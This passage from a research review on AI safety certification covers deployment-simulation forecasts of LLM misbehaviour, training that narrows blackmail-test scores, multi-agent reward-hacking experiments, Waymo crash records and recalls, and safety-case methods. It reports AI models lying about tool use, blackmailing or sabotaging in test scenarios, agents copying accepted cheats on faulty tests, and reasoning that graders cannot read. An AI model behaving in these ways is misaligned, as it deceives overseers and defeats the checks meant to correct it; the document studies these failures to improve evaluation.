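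The experiments covered increases in scale of up to about a thousandfold. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of questions but did not test this. The test questions and the later ones came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not learn from refusals. The method gives a single estimate with no confidence bound. A forecast of trouble is a good reason to delay a release, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence because about a third of the forecasts in the main experiment were too low.

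### Tests built from real conversations

Extrapolation from a small test fails if the test's questions differ from the ones users ask. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers introduced production evaluations, which use real conversations as test material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared forecasts from such evaluations with what happened after release.

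The researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, which the same grader then measures in real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.

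Using real conversations in tests also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of conversations from real use and at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations.

The table compares forecast and observed rates for GPT-5.4 in seven of the 20 categories, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
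|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across three model releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts.

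For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one worked about as well overall as simulation. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore less impressive than it seems, since common faults tend to stay common from one model to the next. Simulation had a clearer advantage in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in eight of them. Forecasts are most useful for such categories, but nobody knows beforehand which they will be.

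The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast that the rate would fall sixfold, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the real product, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They report that they have since fixed the suspected main cause, but only forecasts for later models can show how much this helps.

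An authority could allow for such errors by requiring a margin. If it tolerated 100 bad replies per 100,000, a developer whose past forecasts had been up to 21 times too low would need to forecast fewer than 5. The margin would have to cover underestimates, which occurred in 12 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. It would be based on 60 comparisons involving one company's models, so later forecasts could be further off. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, and made the forecasts for the two earlier releases retrospectively.

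This approach suits faults that occur at least about once in 100,000 replies. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Because the simulation replays how people used the previous model, it may also miss faults that appear only when a new ability changes how people use the new one.

Agents are harder to simulate because their results depend on files, websites and other systems that change, and testing them on the live systems could do real harm. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate the tools' responses. A judge then tried to pick the real run from pairs containing one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the imitating model had the original conversation, the right version of the code, examples of past responses and other aids.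 Without these aids, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. The simulation with aids therefore looked realistic to the judge, which is necessary for a good forecast but does not guarantee one.

Outside assessors usually cannot get a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts for the three GPT-5 releases were off by a factor of about three on average. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 or less. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six types of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which is unsurprising because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Outsiders can therefore check ordinary chatbot faults reasonably well, but they need newer public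 data to do the same for agents.

A fault that the grader overlooks will be missing from both the forecast and the observed rate. Williams and colleagues note that graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning. This method may become less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If graders miss more deception as a result, a forecast could closely match the observed rate while both are far below the true rate.

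### Training that improves only the test score

A test can also lose its predictive value when developers train a model on cases like those in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured this with fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of runs. The researchers then trained versions of it in different ways and compared each version's scores on these scenarios with its results in a broader automated audit.

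Researchers wrote thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour in the test fell only to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training data it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate audit.

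The researchers then tried training examples that were less like the test. In these, the user rather than the assistant faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. This training reduced misbehaviour in the test to about the same level with roughly one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

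A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same problem. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. An authority that saw only the blackmail scores would have had little reason to distinguish between the two models.

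An assessor needs to know what was in the training data to interpret a low score. The experiment shows that good behaviour carried over from one kind of test to another, but even the audit used artificial scenarios, so the experiment does not show that the behaviour carried over to real use. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations their tests do not cover.

Lindsey, writing seven months later, is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalised in experiments on older and mostly smaller models, while Lindsey describes how such training often turns out. An assessor therefore has reason to ask for evidence of generalisation from each new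 model, even when an earlier model trained the same way did well.

### From one model to a system of many agents

Most of the tests described so far examine a single model, but the product people use also includes filters, tools, stored memory and sometimes other agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that a model with strong benchmark scores may still fail once a developer builds it into such a system. For example, a model that tends to invent facts may give a false historical date in a general test. In customer service, it may cite a refund policy that doesn't exist, and as an agent with access to payments, it may send the wrong refund. The institute recommends testing the whole system through the same access users have, with its real filters and memory and faithful copies of its tools.

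Even a thorough test of one agent may not predict how it will behave in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would always fail. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test.

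Agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier work, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An authority that had tested the agents one at a time would expect about one cheat in a team of 16 on such a problem, but the team experiment suggests about 15 if all 16 saw an accepted cheat.

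Both the rate of cheating and the ranking of models could change when the record included an accepted cheat. With no accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%. With one accepted cheat, the rates rose to 86% and 58%, reversing the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is strong evidence about Claude Opus 5.5 in this setting, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result may depend on the task as well as the developer.

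The experiments also show why testing each safeguard separately can mislead. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, which would be an excellent score in a test of the reviewer alone. Yet 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record also cheated, although nearly all of the cheats were labelled as rejected. Agents could still learn how to cheat from the record. A warning from an honest agent helped a lot when the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning after the system had accepted the cheat.

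Cheating sometimes continued beyond the first task. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of the others. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated.

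The same model, with the same weights and the same rule against cheating, can have a failure rate of 7% in one arrangement and 94% in another, so a certificate for the model alone would not account for the effect of the arrangement. These figures do not predict how often deployed teams cheat, because every task involved programming with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

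A certificate for a team of agents would therefore have to specify which models the team contains, how many agents there are, what they can see of each other's work and how the system decides which work to accept. Even a small change to any of these could require new tests. When Vaid gave agents working alone one extra sentence, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

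## Safety records of systems in service

Once a system is in use, its developer can record what it does instead of arguing that a test resembles reality. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, has one of the longest such records. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, they were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been. They were also in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

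### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo takes its crash data from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It counts every crash in which another road user or object touched one of its cars in traffic, regardless of fault. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people in other vehicles.

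1. Researchers collect police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where the robotaxis operate. They leave out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both of their cars and both of their mileages are in the data, so the collision counts twice. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, and counting each one once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.
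3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense districts.
4. For crashes with any injury, they raise the human figure to allow for the 32% that drivers never report to the police.

Waymo does not correct for unreported crashes in the serious-injury and airbag categories, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse by comparison. Other gaps could bias the comparison either way. The benchmark cannot account for the greater danger of late-night driving because the mileage data are yearly averages. None of the five cities gets much snow.

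The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference in safety. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent-model cars.

### The confidence interval for serious crashes

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected from human drivers, a reduction of 94.82%. This implies that its cars had three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The city figures imply the same total, with two crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

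Chance could have substantially affected a count as small as three. Waymo uses the exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare, independent events. The upper limit is 8.77 crashes, the expected number at which a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of recording three or fewer. The lower limit is 0.62, the expected number at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of recording three or more. Dividing both by 271.3 million miles gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. Compared with the human benchmark of 0.21, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The benchmark comes from billions of miles, so its sampling error hardly matters.

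This result would hold even if the data contained fairly large errors. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time, and some of those crashes may turn out to be serious. If three did, the total would double from three to six, and the reduction would still be at least 77%. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would be at least 70%.

The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none over that distance.

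At an average of 25 miles per hour, the upper limit for the whole fleet is about one serious crash per 1.2 million hours. The warehouse robot's certificate allowed one unsafe event per 100,000 hours, so a company with thousands of cars can establish a limit of that order by testing them in use. The aviation target for catastrophic failures is about 800 times stricter than the fleet's limit.

### An independent comparison

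The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers removed many duplicates, as well as events on private land and incidents such as a parking barrier touching a car, which left 736 crashes across all companies. They then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Including doubtful cases, they put 22% of the crashes in this category.

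Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
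| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure is very uncertain, since two crashes in about 560,000 miles are consistent with any rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The overall human rate gives most weight to the places where people drive most, while Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage instead barely changes the result, giving a human rate of 3.8 per million miles and a reduction of 67%.

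Human drivers in San Francisco had the lowest crash rate of the four cities in the IIHS study, but the highest injury-crash rate of the five cities in Waymo's human benchmark. The IIHS study puts their injury-crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars work. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but regulators should know that the choice of benchmark can change the human rate several-fold. The robotaxis had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the IIHS figures and 90% fewer in Waymo's.

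Teoh and colleagues judged a Waymo car to be the main cause of five of the 64 crashes and possibly of five more. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The failure rate in a safety certificate would therefore depend heavily on whether it included all crashes or only those the car caused.

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

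Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) say a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a driverless car "safe". They limit their result to Waymo because no other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Cruise had 41 crashes of this kind in driverless operation before it stopped in October 2023, but nobody outside the company can tell how many miles it drove in that time. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the national reporting system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

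### Why 271 million miles do not meet the 275 million test

Waymo's record does not pass Kalra and Paddock's 2016 test for showing that self-driving cars kill no more people than human drivers do. Its mileage happens to be almost exactly the 275 million miles they calculated for that test.

Their figure applies only if nobody dies. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports to the end of 2024, but in 2025 at least two people died in crashes where another vehicle hit a Waymo, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, near Phoenix. These deaths are weak evidence of how well the robotaxis drive, but they count because the human death rate also includes people who die through somebody else's mistake. With two deaths, the same method requires about 580 million miles.

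The calculation also uses the wrong human rate for these cars. Kalra and Paddock used the national figure for 2013, which covers every kind of road, while Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets. In the areas that the institute studied, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than freeways, counting each vehicle separately. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. If the robotaxis were in only two, that would be encouraging, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough to compare fatal crashes, and it does not publish them as a separate category.

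Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, argues that earlier estimates in the billions of miles were too high and that millions are usually enough. Young and Kalra and Paddock disagree less than this suggests. Young asks only whether the upper limit on the cars' fatal crash rate is below the human rate, and Kalra and Paddock had already estimated millions of miles for much the same question. They estimated billions for measuring the size of an improvement. Young's own estimate for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles, because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes.

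Waymo combines the miles driven by many versions of its software, because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. This is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety, but a certificate covers one version, and a longer record would not solve that problem. Suppose the fleet drives 3 million miles a week and a release stays in use for ten weeks. Human drivers would have about six serious crashes over those 30 million miles, so a release with none would have good evidence that it has fewer serious crashes than they do. Human drivers would have less than one fatal crash over the same distance, so the release's record would provide almost no evidence about deaths. The ten weeks of data would also be complete only when the next release was already in use.

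Waymo uses its own approval process, not crash data, to decide whether a release is safe enough before deploying it. It then uses the crash data to check whether that process works.

### The school-bus recall

The software change matters because a new release can introduce a fault. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, since children may be crossing. Waymo explains how its cars came to break this rule in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

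The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. Neither part of the software was obviously dangerous by itself, and the older feature had not caused this problem before the release.

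Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, mainly as a formality because it had already corrected the software. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally. In an email to Waymo on 24 November, NHTSA referred to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the district asked Waymo to stop driving when children use the buses.

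*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

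The November correction might have worked perfectly and still not prevented this unsafe event, because it removed one cause and a human assistant supplied another. An assessor who tested only the software would have missed the second cause, since the assistant is also part of the system that decides whether the car moves.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a completed recall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the software fix was fully installed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential and has not yet decided whether the fix failed. Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since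 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

If Waymo is right, its later changes probably helped, though the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. Citations also miss some illegal passes, because a car gets one only if a camera or a police officer catches it and somebody follows up. To show whether the changes worked, we would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met, and how many they passed illegally, before and after each change.

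### How a good average can hide a repeated fault

None of the violations in Waymo's recall report caused a collision, so they added nothing to its crash figures. Even if some had, the average might barely have changed. Suppose one violation in 1,000 seriously injures a child. The 24 violations in Austin would then add an expected 0.024 serious crashes to Waymo's three. With 24,000 violations, the expected total would be 27, and Waymo could still report less than half as many serious crashes as human drivers, but few parents would accept that as a reason to leave the fault unfixed.

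An average over all miles weights each situation by how often it occurs. The cars spend very little of their time near stopped school buses, so they could break the rule at every one and still have an excellent overall record. To prevent this, a certificate would need a separate limit on violations per school bus encounter. Other situations in which the public expects particular care would also need their own limits, which can be set only if someone anticipates those situations.

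Freeway driving is a second example. In 2026, NHTSA published a recall notice for Waymo software that might drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars then entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and at the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It issued a second recall the same day because cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand.

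Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so the average could not have revealed the fault. The 95% figure and the California ban are both reasonable because they concern different roads and different events.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars operate. It did the same after a recall over cars driving into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026. Such a restriction is often easier to defend in certification than a software correction, because an assessor can readily confirm that a car stays off freeways but needs to see many encounters with closed lanes to confirm that it now recognises them.

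These cases also show that field monitoring can catch problems early. Waymo noticed the school-bus problem within weeks, when it was still rare, and could update every car in less than two weeks because it owns them all. A manufacturer that sells cars to the public would find it harder to notice such a problem and to update every car.

### What the record shows about reinforcement learning

In 2022, Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, first to imitate human drivers and then to combine imitation with reinforcement learning that rewarded avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In simulation, the combined method had 38% fewer failures in the hardest situations than imitation alone. Imitation alone was good enough in easy situations, which the recordings covered well.

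It is plausible that reinforcement learning contributes to the low crash rate of Waymo's cars, but the road record cannot confirm it. The record reflects the whole system of sensors, maps, prediction software, learned driving behaviour, rules and remote assistants, on roads and in weather that Waymo has selected. The cars also keep to speed limits and have no driver who could be drunk or distracted by a phone, advantages they would have without reinforcement learning. To measure reinforcement learning's contribution, Waymo would have to compare otherwise identical cars trained with and without it.

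### Learned controllers in cooling and chemical plants

Reinforcement learning has a more clearly defined task in industrial plants. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind described a system that controlled data centre cooling by itself, after an earlier version had only advised the operators. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfied a list of safety limits, and discarded actions whose effects the networks could not predict with confidence.

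The local control system checked each instruction again before carrying it out. The operators could return to conventional control at any time and kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle. This method of predicting and then searching is related to the methods that train robots but simpler than them, and DeepMind's later work built on it. Jerry Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning had cut the energy use of cooling systems at two commercial sites by about 9% and 13%.

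Energy savings measure a controller's reward, not its safety. An assessor would need to know how many hours the controller ran, how often a temperature went outside its limits and how often the conventional system had to take over. Without the last figure, a clean record might be due mostly to the backup, as it was for the simulated hopping robot whose shield intervened at every step. A backup for a cooling system also usually has time to act because buildings warm up slowly, but it would not have that much time in a car about to hit somebody.

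The chemical industry has used a learned controller where mistakes could be more serious. For 35 days in early 2022, reinforcement learning software from the Japanese company Yokogawa operated the valves of a distillation column in a field test with the chemical company JSR. JSR's synthetic-rubber business passed to ENEOS that year, and ENEOS Materials officially adopted the software in 2023. Even if nothing went wrong in the test, 840 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one per 280 hours. A full year without a failure would lower that limit to about one per 2,900 hours. A single plant therefore cannot accumulate evidence as quickly as a robotaxi fleet. Combining the records of many plants would require grounds for treating their controllers as the same system, even though engineers train them separately for each site.

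## Safety cases and what regulators accept

A year of operation without incident at one chemical plant would not justify a certificate by itself, but it could help alongside a proof about the backup controller and tests of the sensors. In several industries, the developer or operator explains how such evidence fits together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people.

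### Claims, argument, evidence and doubts

A safety case opens with a claim, such as that release 3.2 of the warehouse robot will have no more than one unsafe event per 100,000 hours under its stated operating conditions. Engineers explain why this claim would follow from several smaller ones, and they keep dividing claims until each can rest directly on evidence, such as a test report or a proof. They also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. They either answer each defeater with more evidence or list it as a remaining risk for the authority to accept or refuse.

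The argument in a safety case matters because accurate evidence may not support the claim. If the robot's safety filter assumes that the brakes can slow the robot at 2 m/s², a test on an unloaded robot doesn't show that they can do so with a full load. Spelling out the argument makes the missing full-load test easier to notice.

A sketch of the robot's case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
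|---|---|---|
| The filter slows the robot in time for everyone the sensors detect | Computer-checked proof | The proof assumes that people move at no more than 2 m/s |
| The brakes achieve 2 m/s² | Tests with a full load and worn tyres | Somebody may spill oil |
| The sensors detect everyone | Failure rates of the parts, and trials with people crouching or carrying boxes | Someone may be lying down or leaning from a shelf |
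| The warehouse stays within the operating conditions | Site survey and measured walking speeds | Staff may run during a fire alarm |
| The delivered robot is the one that the engineers assessed | Release number and a digital fingerprint of the software | A technician may change the settings on site |

The neural network that steers the robot has no separate row because the filter overrides it. The sensors are the weakest part of the case if they rely on another neural network. The developers could instead use a conventional laser scanner whose parts fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Engineers can calculate that rate from the parts, as they do for an aircraft's pumps, and these faults would use at most a tenth of the certificate's allowance. But a scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor will miss someone leaning from a shelf even when it works perfectly, so the sensor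 row remains uncertain.

Doubt about a single assumption can be enough to defeat the safety case. Suppose the site survey finds that someone runs in one encounter out of 10,000. If the robot meets ten people an hour, the proof's assumption fails once every 1,000 hours. If one in ten of those encounters ends in a close pass at speed, the robot has an unsafe event every 10,000 hours, which is ten times the permitted rate. The developers would then have to set the filter to assume that people move faster, which would slow the robot down.

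### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Many learned controllers have no filter that is enough on its own to show they are safe, so the safety case must include evidence about the learning itself. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for doing this with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The paper illustrates it with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a destination before its energy runs out after 250 time steps, while avoiding one obstacle and spending little time in unsafe zones.

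1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component. The vehicle must reach its destination with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.
2. **Requirements.** The team restates these requirements in terms that the engineers can build to. For an object detector, this would mean tolerated rates of missed and false detections. A policy that controls the whole vehicle simply inherits the vehicle's requirements, because an action is usually safe or unsafe only as part of a sequence.
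3. **Data management.** Supervised learning needs data sets at this stage, but a reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data as it acts. The team therefore writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, and justifies the simulator's accuracy and coverage. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see.
4. **Model learning.** The developers train the policy, record their design choices, including the reward, and run the internal tests.
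5. **Verification.** The separate team carries out its own plan, which should include situations where the policy is likely to fail.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers put the policy into the complete system, test it in realistic scenarios and log the sequences of actions that led to errors.

Each stage also produces a piece of the written argument. If a requirement fails, the team returns to an earlier stage.

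The developers tested their vehicle in 1,000 random trials. The verification team ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's journeys, then used a program to check the model against the requirements.

| Measure | Requirement | Internal tests | Random trials | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
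|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three targets in the general tests but missed two when it started near the obstacle. The separate team found this weakness, which the developers' own tests had hidden by averaging the results. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the third stage, and the vehicle never reached the sixth.

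An assessor would still have several objections to the evidence. Imrie and colleagues give no confidence bounds, and the 60.2% success rate is very close to the 60% pass mark. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score at least 60% in more than a quarter of such tests. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but Imrie and colleagues report only an average, so some missions may have gone far over the limit. The model checking adds less evidence than it appears to, because its probabilities come from more trials in the same simulator.

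The written formulas also contain two errors. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative cost, so the vehicle would gain 10 points for hitting the obstacle. One of the formal requirements swaps the codes for "collision" and "goal", so it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the program used the intended versions, and neither error matters in a teaching example. In a real safety case, an authority would approve the written version. Good results make readers less likely to check it.

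### Confirmation bias

The most common criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and recommended that analysts try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Engineers had recently completed the safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that preparing it had been the best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire, but that the people doing so assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

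Supporters reply that whoever writes a safety case should also have to attack it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends that AI developers' safety frameworks use Assurance 2.0, a method in which the case's writers search for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong) and record them in the case with their answers. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that AI frameworks draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and give too little detail about which risks are tolerable. A reviewer can challenge the choice of boundary and the tolerated risks more easily in a written case than in a collection of test scores.

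This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A developer can also choose flattering tests without writing a safety case, but authors who want approval may record only the doubts they can answer. AMLAS-RL's hidden verification plan gives better protection, provided that the second team does not depend on the first for its budget or promotion. An authority could go further and pay outsiders to write the case against the system.

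### Why a case rarely yields one number

The robot's certificate requires 95% confidence. Suppose its safety case depends on five claims, and the assessor has 95% confidence in each. If errors in the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the only safe method is to add up the 5% doubt in each claim, which guarantees just 75% confidence overall. Guaranteeing 95% would require 99% confidence in each of the five claims. With 20 claims at 95% each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero.

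The individual confidence figures are also hard to obtain. Testing a brake produces a confidence level, but asserting that the list of hazards is complete does not. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They showed that the methods can give implausible results and found little evidence that they would be trustworthy in practice.

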